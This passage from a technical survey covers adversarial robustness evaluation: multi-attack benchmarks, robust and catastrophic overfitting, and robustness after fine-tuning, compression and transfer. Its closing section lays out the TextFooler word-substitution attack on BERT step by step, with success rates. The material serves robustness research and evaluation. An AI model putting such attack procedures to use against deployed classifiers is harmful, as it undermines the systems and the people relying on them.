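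Fog is the exception, because perceptual training did best there and the ordinary network beat every network trained against ℓp attacks. RobustBench's networks also did badly in random fog, so they are weak against fog even when no attacker places it.

The images broken by these eight attacks overlap much less than those broken under the three norms. E-AT's lowest score against any one attack is 30.5%, under frames, but its union score is about half that. A union score adds the most to the separate scores when, as here, different families break different images.

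### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench*, a CIFAR-10 leaderboard for robustness to many families of attack. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, ReColor, two kinds of warp, two kinds of JPEG attack and LPIPS. No model had been trained on more than about 12% of the attacks.

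To compare attacks with different units, they measure how hard each one is to resist. For every attack at every strength, they train a small ResNet on that attack alone and record its accuracy. A model's competitiveness ratio on an attack is then

100 × ( accuracy of the model / accuracy of the specialist )

Suppose a model has 40% accuracy under a colour attack where the specialist has 50%, and 6% under a warp where the specialist has 60%. The model's accuracy is 80% of the specialist's on the first attack and 10% on the second, so its average score is 45 and its worst-case score is 10. The worst-case score uses only the single worst attack, while a union score combines attacks image by image.

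The top model on the leaderboard has an average score of 67.76, so it is about two thirds as accurate as the specialists. It was trained against three norms with extra data. The second-place model, at 65.44, was trained against ℓ2 attacks only, with a million synthetic images. More data may therefore matter about as much for the average as training on more norms. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues added synthetic images to the perceptual training of a ResNet, and its score rose to 69.14. They call this the best result so far, but they used weaker ℓp attacks and say the scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

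The worst-case scores are far lower, and the best is 3.30. The specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the top model's accuracy under its worst attack is at most 3.3%. Random guessing gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, so every model on the leaderboard does worse than guessing under at least one attack.

Warps account for much of the models' weakness. Averaged over all strengths, the best model scores only 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against the other kind of warp. The usual remedies don't clearly help. Extra data left the worst-case score about the same, and larger ResNets generally scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they overfit to the attacks used in training.

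### Is the worst case a fair standard?

An attacker can target the model's weakest point, so a low worst-case score describes a real weakness. With a ratio of 3.30, the specialist was about 30 times as accurate as the model on the same kind of attack, so the altered images must still contain something that identifies the class. The low scores therefore can't come only from attacks that ruin the image.

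But a single model may be unable to match all the specialists. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, one specialist has 95% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and another has about 97.6% under ℓ1 attacks, yet no classifier can average more than 50% across the two attack types. Gradient masking may also inflate some specialists' measured accuracy, as it did for networks on MNIST, which would make every other model's ratio too low.

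The scores are also so low that the ranking is hard to interpret. A program that ignores the image and always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time under any attack. Its ratio would be at least 10 on every attack, well above the top score of 3.30. The third-place network, at 2.47, was trained with manifold regularisation, a method that had scored 1.35% on RobustBench in 2020 with a different network.

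Dai and colleagues also publish a stability constant, which measures how much accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. A classifier that always answers "cat" would also get a perfect score on this measure, so neither number is useful without the average and the accuracy on unchanged images.

Worst-case scores depend heavily on how strong the attacks are. Croce and Hein used one strength for each of their eight attacks. The networks trained with "max" and E-AT beat random guessing even on the union score, which is stricter than the worst case over the same attacks. MultiRobustBench takes the minimum over 180 attacks, so one attack at one strength can determine a model's score. Evaluators could make the worst case more informative by removing strengths at which human raters no longer recognise the object and publishing the score at each remaining strength.

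## Robustness during training, after fine-tuning and after compression

Training a model for longer, fine-tuning it or compressing it can change its robustness while leaving its accuracy on unperturbed inputs almost the same. A robustness score therefore applies only to the version tested.

### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't help on new data. Overfitting usually does little harm to deep networks in ordinary training, and their accuracy on test images tends to keep improving as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does more harm in adversarial training.

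Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at ε = 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, the network had 56.8% accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD. Its loss on attacked training images kept falling after that, but its accuracy on attacked test images dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. They call this robust overfitting.

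The table gives their results as percent accuracy under PGD. The figures for the end of training are averages over the last five passes. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and attack | Best checkpoint | End of training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
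| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

For ImageNet, they took published robust models and continued training them, which destroyed most of the models' robustness.

The timing made the sudden cut in the learning rate a possible cause, so Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules. The curves became smoother, but robust accuracy still fell, and the best checkpoint was less robust than with the sudden cut. They also tried wider networks, whose best checkpoints were more robust, but at every width the final checkpoint was still much less robust than the best one.

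Standard remedies for overfitting helped less than stopping training early. The next table gives results for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, using held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
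| Cutout, which masks part of each image | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 59.8 | 52.9 |

In the first row, the second figure is for the checkpoint chosen using held-out images. Only the extra images raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by much, which fits their importance in the RobustBench rankings. Rice and colleagues attribute the fall in the extra-images row mainly to large swings in robust accuracy from one training pass to the next, rather than to overfitting.

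### Choosing a checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint can make an ordinary training method look like an advance. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, was reported to reach 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the usual figures for PGD training. That result came from the checkpoint that did best on the test set. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%.

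Rice and colleagues then picked the best checkpoint of plain PGD training in the same way, and it scored 57.7% with the same architecture and 20-step attack. Much of the new method's apparent gain had come from comparing its early checkpoint with a late checkpoint of plain PGD training. They conclude that early stopping alone could match virtually all the improvements claimed for newer training methods by 2020.

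Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can inflate that score, because the test set is no longer independent of the choice. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used those to choose. The chosen checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the highest test score. Choosing by test score thus inflated the result by only 0.2 points here, far less than the loss from training without early stopping.

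Researchers should publish the chosen checkpoint's score on a separate test set, which gives a fair estimate, rather than its score on the held-out images used to choose it. With 1,000 held-out images and an accuracy near 53%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the highest of many checkpoint scores is probably too high by chance. Researchers comparing training methods can also report both the best and last checkpoints, as Robey and colleagues did.

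### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is much faster with FGSM than with PGD, but networks trained on FGSM examples can quickly lose all their robustness to stronger attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 13th epoch, test accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped, while accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both the training and the test images.

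In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting PGD on its training images but fails on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, it fails on the training images too, because it has overfitted to a weak attack rather than to particular images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this problem in *Fast is better than free*, where they saw PGD accuracy on training data fall to zero.

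In their CIFAR-10 table, small changes in the training attack determine whether a network collapses. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts at ε = 8/255.

| Training attack | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
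| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93 | 40.38 | 9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

The collapse in robustness does not show up in ordinary accuracy. The two networks with no robustness left have ordinary accuracies of 85.18% and 86.05%, among the highest in the table.

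Wong and colleagues think that the successful versions work because their examples cover the whole budget. For example, if a pixel has value 100 and the budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM from the original image can produce only 92 or 108, or 100 if the gradient is zero, so the network never trains on the other values in that range. If the attack instead starts from a random value between 92 and 108 and takes a step of 10, it can produce values inside the range. A start at 95 with a positive gradient, for instance, gives 105. With a step of 16, any start reaches or passes the limit, and clipping leaves the pixel at 92 or 108. The random start then doesn't widen the set of values the network trains on, and the network collapses as it does without one.

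The paper's claim that FGSM training from a random starting point is as effective as PGD training is too strong. PGD training with the same time-saving techniques was 4.6 percentage points more robust than the best FGSM version. FGSM training matches PGD training only when compared with an older PGD result of 45.80%, which used a different architecture and was measured with a weaker attack.

Whether a network collapses can also depend on chance. Wong and colleagues repeated an earlier randomised version of FGSM training with ten random seeds, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so one good run was little evidence that the next would also be good. Their own version averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

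*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking. Once masking makes the single FGSM step ineffective, training on the resulting examples no longer improves robustness. In the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) links the start of the collapse to "abnormal" examples, which the attack generates during training but which fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which leads to more of them. Lin found that suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse.

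Random starts are only a partial cure. With a budget of 16/255, Lin's network collapsed in the ninth pass even with a random start. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several other remedies:

- FGSM-SDI learns a starting perturbation for each image.
- FGSM-MEP uses information from earlier passes to choose the starting point.
- N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and doesn't project them back into the budget.
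- GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at the original and the attacked image point in different directions.

The problem is still current enough that *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods avoid it.

Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all happen because the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. Rice and colleagues treat robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate. Both views can be right, because one cause could have different effects under different training attacks.

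A developer can catch the collapse by occasionally running PGD on a small batch of training images, as Wong and colleagues did for early stopping. Tracking FGSM accuracy would not reveal it. In the FGSM-trained network that Robey and colleagues tested, FGSM accuracy changed by 0.04 points between the best and last checkpoints, while ten-step PGD accuracy fell by 41 points.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

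Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness throughout this process. They took a vision transformer trained on 14 million ImageNet images in 21,843 classes and fine-tuned it on five datasets with seven methods. They tested robustness using 15-step PGD with a budget of 1/255.

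Fine-tuned models can reach high accuracy within a few passes through the data, so testing once per pass would miss most of the change. Li and colleagues tested every 50 updates up to update 700, every 1,000 up to update 3,000, and every 6,000 after that.

On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, four of the methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around update 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end. Part of the early rise is unavoidable, because the new final layer starts with random weights and robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the later fall, because it was still rising or steady. A developer who kept the most accurate version would have had less than half the robust accuracy reached around update 400.

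Li and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness during fine-tuning to non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues described as patterns that help classification but that a small perturbation can reverse. On Li and colleagues' account, early updates reuse what the network learned in pretraining, and later ones gain the last points of accuracy from these features.

To compare the methods, they plotted each saved version by its ordinary and robust accuracy and kept only the versions that no other version beat on both. For example, a version with 85% ordinary and 8% robust accuracy is dropped if another has 90% and 10%, but one with 80% and 25% stays because its robust accuracy is higher. The table below gives the area under the remaining points, which is larger when a method offers better combinations of the two accuracies.

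| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Only the bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | Smaller versions of adapters | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
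| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale internal values | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Only the final layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit is 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter leads on the other three datasets, by 24% over the average on Caltech256, 34.6% on the birds and 57.5% on the dogs. (These percentages follow from the table, and the paper's text attaches several of them to the wrong dataset.)

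Li and colleagues conclude that changing peripheral parts of the network suits simple tasks, while changing the layers around attention suits harder ones. Their table only weakly supports the claim about harder tasks. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets, and Adapter and LoRA, which also work in or around the attention layers, have the two lowest areas on Caltech256.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that training more parameters makes a model more fragile, but it contains an error. The argument uses a linear classifier with d weakly informative features, all with weight 1/d, and models fine-tuning as adding another 1/d to k of those weights. Full fine-tuning (k = d) then doubles every weight. This doubles every score without changing its sign, so the classifier makes the same predictions and is exactly as robust as before. The paper finds a difference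 because its formula counts the reweighted features as new, independent ones.

Robustness differed more clearly between tasks. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly steady as accuracy rose by its last two percentage points. On Caltech256 and the bird and dog datasets, it fell sharply over the last ten. The pretrained model could already recognize all ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas telling 200 bird species apart takes fine details that pretraining had not required.

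Robustness to a change of image style followed a different pattern. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one style, such as photographs or sketches, and tested it on others. During fine-tuning, accuracy on the new styles rose, levelled off, and declined only slightly at the end. Full fine-tuning was the most accurate method on new styles, at about 73%, although it was one of the weaker methods under attack. Tests on unfamiliar styles and adversarial attacks therefore can't substitute for each other.

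All these models started from ordinary pretraining, and Li and colleagues left adversarially trained models and black-box attacks to future work. The perturbation budget was also an eighth of the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10, so the results show how models gain and lose a small amount of robustness, not how well fine-tuning preserves a strong defence.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, compared the convolutional networks ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 after fine-tuning on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They conclude that no network is the most robust on every dataset, but their attacks were too weak to support a ranking. The lowest accuracy under PGD was higher than the lowest under FGSM in 7 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. For MobileNetV2 on MNIST, it was 69.62% under PGD and 10.22% under FGSM. Random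 noise reduced ResNet50's accuracy on MNIST to 7.31%, while FGSM reduced it only to 36.94%. They tested the models only after fine-tuning, so their results don't show what fine-tuning changed.

### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning removes weights, or whole neurons and filters. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Developers usually check that the smaller model is still accurate, but accuracy depends only on whether each image's margin is positive. The distance to the decision boundary depends on the size of the margin and how fast it changes. If an image has a margin of 2 with a gradient of length 10, the boundary is about 2/10 = 0.2 away. A compressed model with a margin of 1.9 and a gradient of length 19 gives the same label, but the boundary is only about 0.1 away.

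Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain why some forms of compression should steepen a network in this way. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, whose singular values measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. A layer is easy to compress if a few singular values are much larger than the rest, because a developer can discard the small ones with little loss.

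Two layers with singular values (5, 5, 5, 5) and (9, 3, 3, 1) have the same overall size, because the squares add up to 100 in both cases. Keeping only the largest value preserves 25% of that total in the first layer and 81% in the second, which makes the second much easier to compress. But the second layer can also stretch a perturbation of length 0.1 to 0.9, compared with at most 0.5 in the first, so an attacker who finds the most-stretched direction gets nearly twice the effect from a perturbation of the same length.

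Barsbey and colleagues express this as an upper bound on the largest stretch:

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) × (√h / k) × ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖_F is the overall size, h is the number of rows, k is the number of dominant singular values, and r is the share of the sum of singular values that lies outside those k. The spread s is 0 if the dominant values are equal, and approaches 1 as the smallest of them shrinks relative to the largest. With k = 1, the bound is 5 for the first layer and 11.25 for the second. A similar bound covers layers in which a few neurons dominate. Barsbey and colleagues combined the bounds for all the layers of a small network. The result was about ten times too high, but it correlated closely with the measured damage from attacks (0.947).

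They tested the idea by fine-tuning pretrained transformers with a penalty that concentrates each layer's weights in fewer neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ℓ∞ budget was 2/255.

| Strength of penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, no attack | ViT, under attack | Swin on SVHN, no attack | Swin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
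| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin transformer lost only 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy but 30.1 points of robust accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues saw the same pattern in adversarially trained networks, and in a ResNet-18 that they tested with Square Attack and the full AutoAttack, so a weakness in one attack probably doesn't explain the pattern.

These models were easier to compress, but Barsbey and colleagues had not yet compressed them. In a separate test, they pruned filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The network trained without the penalty was the most robust before pruning, but it lost accuracy and robustness quickly as they removed more filters. The network trained with the penalty was less robust at first but retained its accuracy and robustness much better. A developer who plans to prune heavily may therefore have to accept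 lower robustness before pruning.

After pruning, developers usually fine-tune the network briefly to recover accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues found that this step can itself harm robustness. As they pruned more, robustness after fine-tuning fell much faster than ordinary accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples. Testing only accuracy after fine-tuning would therefore miss the loss of robustness.

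Sparsity is not always harmful. A penalty that removes individual weights rather than whole neurons partly offset the damage under ℓ∞ attacks, and other researchers have reported that moderate sparsity improves robustness. Barsbey and colleagues also reduced the damage by setting the amount of pruning separately for each layer and by keeping the dominant filters close in size. They suggest combining moderate pruning with quantisation instead of relying on heavy pruning alone.

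### Compressed EEG decoders

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found much less change in decoders that use electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. They used recordings from nine people and trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, with three random seeds.

They pruned 30%, 50% or 70% of the individual weights, then fine-tuned the networks. They also quantised networks to 8 bits, either after training or with further training that accounts for the rounding. Because rounding blocks gradients, they attacked simulated quantised networks that provide usable gradients, much as BPDA does.

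To measure transfer between versions, they compared the accuracy lost to a transferred attack with the accuracy lost to a direct one:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means that adversarial examples made on another version are as effective as those made on the target. The table gives accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD with five restarts, at ε = 0.005 on the standardised signal.

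| Decoder and version | No attack | Direct PGD | Transfer from full-precision version | Transfer to full-precision version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 | – | – |
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 58.38 | 23.60 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| EEGNet, 70% pruned | 25.96 | 24.01 | – | – |
| EEGNet, 8-bit after training | 57.42 | 22.57 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit with further training | 57.45 | 22.52 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
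| ShallowConvNet, full precision | 57.73 | 42.39 | – | – |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 57.47 | 42.12 | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit after training | 57.60 | 42.08 | 0.979 | 0.996 |

The 70%-pruned EEGNet has the highest accuracy under attack of any EEGNet version, but only because it barely beats random guessing even without an attack. Accuracy under white-box attack hardly differs among the versions that still work.

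Transferred attacks were weaker than direct attacks for the half-pruned versions of both networks, in both directions and for all nine people. The half-pruned versions' gradients were also less similar to those of the full-precision versions, with cosines of 0.921 for EEGNet and 0.901 for ShallowConvNet, compared with at least 0.996 for the 8-bit versions. This fits the explanation of transfer by Demontis and colleagues, though gradient similarity did not reliably predict how transfer varied from person to person.

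The effect is small in absolute terms. At a transfer efficiency of 0.928, accuracy was about 25.3% under the transferred attack and 22.8% under a direct one. When half the weights were pruned, attacks made without the exact version left accuracy only about 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than direct attacks did, across both networks and directions. Someone who publishes a full-precision decoder and ships an 8-bit copy gives attackers almost everything they need to attack the copy.

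These results don't contradict those of Barsbey and colleagues, whose large losses came from concentrating whole neurons, because Rehman and Shafique removed scattered individual weights. Rehman and Shafique make no claim about other kinds of pruning or other signals.

They also ran the 8-bit versions on a small NVIDIA computer to check whether the simulation matched real hardware. The real and simulated versions gave the same answer in about 97% to 98% of cases for EEGNet and 95% for ShallowConvNet, with or without an attack. Compression had not made EEGNet more robust, and the 8-bit version ran at less than half the full-precision speed on this hardware because some steps stayed in 32 bits and data had to be converted between formats.

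### Compressing the image instead of the model

JPEG compression changes the input but not the weights, and its effect depends on whether the attacker perturbs the input before or after compression. If the attack comes first, the classifier receives C(x + δ), where C is the compression, and compression may remove part of the perturbation δ. This is why researchers have used JPEG as a purifier. If the attack comes after compression, the classifier receives C(x) + δ, with the perturbation intact.

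Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, studied attacks made after images are compressed. On CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on the original images and 8.5% on compressed ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller, 18.72% against 13.14%, and PGD reduced accuracy to zero with or without compression.

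Some researchers argue that compression discards information the classifier uses, which shrinks its margins and brings the decision boundary closer. This is plausible, but their proof does not establish it. They assume that the logits change by at most L per unit of change in the input, and conclude that an image with margin m can withstand changes of at most m/L. Their assumption instead implies that the image can withstand changes of at least m/L, because no smaller change can reduce the margin to zero. Reducing m lowers this guarantee but doesn't prove that the actual distance to the decision boundary has shrunk.

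The experiment has a similar weakness. Evans and colleagues say that the perturbation budgets were identical, but their default settings list an FGSM budget of 0.01 without compression and 0.02 with it. They also list five PGD steps without compression and ten with it. Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 omit accuracy on unattacked compressed images, so some of the extra errors may come from JPEG compression alone.

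The budget also means something different in the two cases. If compression shifts a pixel by 10/255 and the attacker then shifts it by 5/255, the result can be 15/255 from the original. The attacker also needs a way to change the image after compression, such as access to the system between the compressor and the classifier. A person who uploads a photograph to a site that compresses it acts before compression, so Evans and colleagues' results don't describe that threat.

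### Transfer between versions of one model

An attacker often has access to a model closely related to the target. Suppose a company downloads a public image encoder, freezes it, and trains a new final layer for its own labels. The attacker can download the same encoder but doesn't have the final layer. The public model may not include the company's labels, which would make the usual classification loss unhelpful, so the attacker targets the encoder's features instead.

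If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x, and w_y and w_j are the final layer's weights for the correct label and another label, then the margin between the two labels is (w_y − w_j)·φ(x), ignoring bias terms. A perturbation that moves the features by d changes this margin by (w_y − w_j)·d. The attacker can compute d but doesn't know the weights. Suppose the features are (2, 1) and the difference in weights is (1, 0.5), so the margin is 2.5. Moving the features by (−2, −1.5) lowers the margin to −0.25 and changes the predicted label. Moving them the same distance by (1.5, −2) raises the margin to 3.

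The attacker can get around this by choosing a second image that the company's model should label differently, and perturbing the first image until its features resemble the second's. If the features matched exactly, the company's model would give both images the same label, whatever its final layer contained. A small perturbation budget may not allow an exact match, but the attacker can use the public encoder to measure how close the features are.

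When the company trains the whole network, the encoder changes too and this argument weakens. The success of the transferred attack depends on how similar the gradients of the two versions remain. The number of trained parameters predicts this similarity poorly, because changing a few bias terms can change a network's behaviour a great deal.

Barsbey and colleagues showed that a classifier built on a pretrained model can inherit that model's weakness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of their penalty, froze it, and trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The new classifier was less robust when the base model was more compressible. They attacked the new classifier directly, so the experiment doesn't show that attacks transfer to it from the base model. The purifier experiments of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in which the attacker had access to everything except the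 purifier, are closer to a test of transfer between versions of a model.

An early checkpoint from the target's own training run is another possible surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models with smoother losses make better surrogates, and a network early in training may be smoother than the finished one. But its weights are further from the target's, which should make the gradients less alike. The best surrogate may therefore come from the middle of training. An evaluator could test this by generating adversarial examples on each saved checkpoint and computing the transfer efficiency against the final model.

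Early checkpoints could also help detect gradient masking. If masking began partway through training, a checkpoint from before that point may still have useful gradients, and adversarial examples made on it might fool the finished network more often than a direct attack would.

### What to measure at each stage

| Version | Measurements | Why another score can't replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints during training | PGD accuracy on training images and on held-out images | A fall on held-out images alone points to robust overfitting, and a collapse on both points to catastrophic overfitting |
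| The chosen checkpoint | A strong attack on test images that played no part in the choice | The score used for choosing is partly luck, and a quick PGD attack may miss errors |
| A fine-tuned model | Ordinary and robust accuracy on the new task, with frequent tests early on | The base model's score refers to other labels and other images |
| A pruned or quantised model | A direct attack after compression, and another after any repair by fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy can recover while robustness does not |
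| The model on its final device | Agreement with the tested version, on clean and attacked inputs | The device may round numbers differently from the simulation |
| A system that compresses its inputs | Accuracy on compressed images without an attack, then attacks before and after compression | Attackers at different points in the system can make different changes |
| A model with public relatives | Transfer in both directions between versions | Versions with equal white-box scores can differ in how well attacks transfer |

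Running a full set of attacks on every version of a model would take too much computation, but most of these tests can use far less. Wong and colleagues detected a collapse in robustness with only a small batch of images, and Li and colleagues tested often only while the model was changing quickly. Developers can save the full set of attacks for versions they intend to release, but they have to repeat it if they prune or fine-tune the model afterwards.

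## Text, tabular, malware and audio classifiers

An attacker can change any pixel of an image by a small amount and still have a valid image. Most other inputs are easier to make invalid. For example, a loan application can't list a negative income, and a program with a few altered bytes may no longer run. Attacks on these inputs need different limits on what they may change, and often a different search method.

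| Input | What replaces the norm ball | How attacks search |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Limits on changes to meaning, grammar and the number of words | Try replacement words, scored by the classifier |
| Table rows | A norm limit, plus rules that every row must obey | Gradient steps with repairs, then a genetic algorithm |
| Malware | The program must still run and do the same thing | Alter the detector's features, or the program itself |
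| Audio | Listeners should hear the same speech | Gradient steps on the waveform, or effects such as noise and pitch shifts |

### A word-substitution attack, step by step

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) gives the usual conditions for a successful attack on a text x with label y:

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε_min

Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, often the cosine between vectors that a neural network computes from the two texts. A larger ε_min makes a text attack harder, whereas a larger ε makes an image attack easier.

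TextFooler, a widely studied attack, works roughly as follows:

1. Rank the words by how much they affect the classifier's answer, for example by deleting each one and recording how far the correct label's score falls.
2. For the top word, collect the 50 nearest words in a vector space that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Discard any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.5, or that takes the similarity of the whole text below 0.878.
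4. If a remaining candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the text most similar, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and go to the next word.

TextFooler needs only the classifier's scores, so it is a black-box attack. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran it on the language model BERT, fine-tuned as a classifier. The attack succeeded on 85% of news articles and 90% of Yelp reviews.

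### How often the meaning changes

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows both good and bad word substitutions. A good one changed "film" to "films" in a negative review, which made BERT classify it as positive. In a bad one, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning. The average rating was 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers consider necessary. When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

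Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers about single substitutions shown in context. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) instead showed whole reviews to 378 people and asked whether each was positive or negative. The table gives percentages for the four attacks that both teams studied.

| Attack | Success on Yelp | Substitutions rated above "somewhat agree" | Altered reviews that people labelled correctly |
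|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.5 | 24 | 85.9 |
| PWWS | 92.2 | 13 | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 93.5 | 7 | 71.1 |
| BAE | 31.5 | 3 | 55.4 |

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They count a text as valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable, and they assume that substitutions are independent. If 24% of substitutions are acceptable, a text with three has only a 1.4% chance of being valid.

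Dyrmishi and colleagues report a much lower figure. People mislabelled 28% of the reviews altered by nine attacks and 11% of the original reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points.

The two studies measure different things, since a substitution can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment. Whether a classifier is wrong depends only on the label, so Dyrmishi and colleagues' test is the better guide to robustness. By that test, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors, while people labelled BAE's altered reviews with close to chance accuracy. Meaning matters more to an attacker who needs to get a message to a reader. Such an attacker would also worry that people recognised 60% of the altered reviews as computer-edited.

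*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate that counts only the altered texts that readers would accept as having the same meaning. If an attack changes the label of 90 texts out of 100 and readers accept 60% of those, the real rate is 54%.

A low rate of substitutions that fool a classifier and keep the meaning doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because the search may have missed better ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who could see the classifier's response as they edited the text found many such substitutions.

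Different similarity limits also make published success rates hard to compare. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an earlier genetic attack, but it accepted words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the earlier attack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues found the genetic search more successful when both attacks used the same limits. They attributed the problem to the lack of a shared definition and a standardised evaluation.

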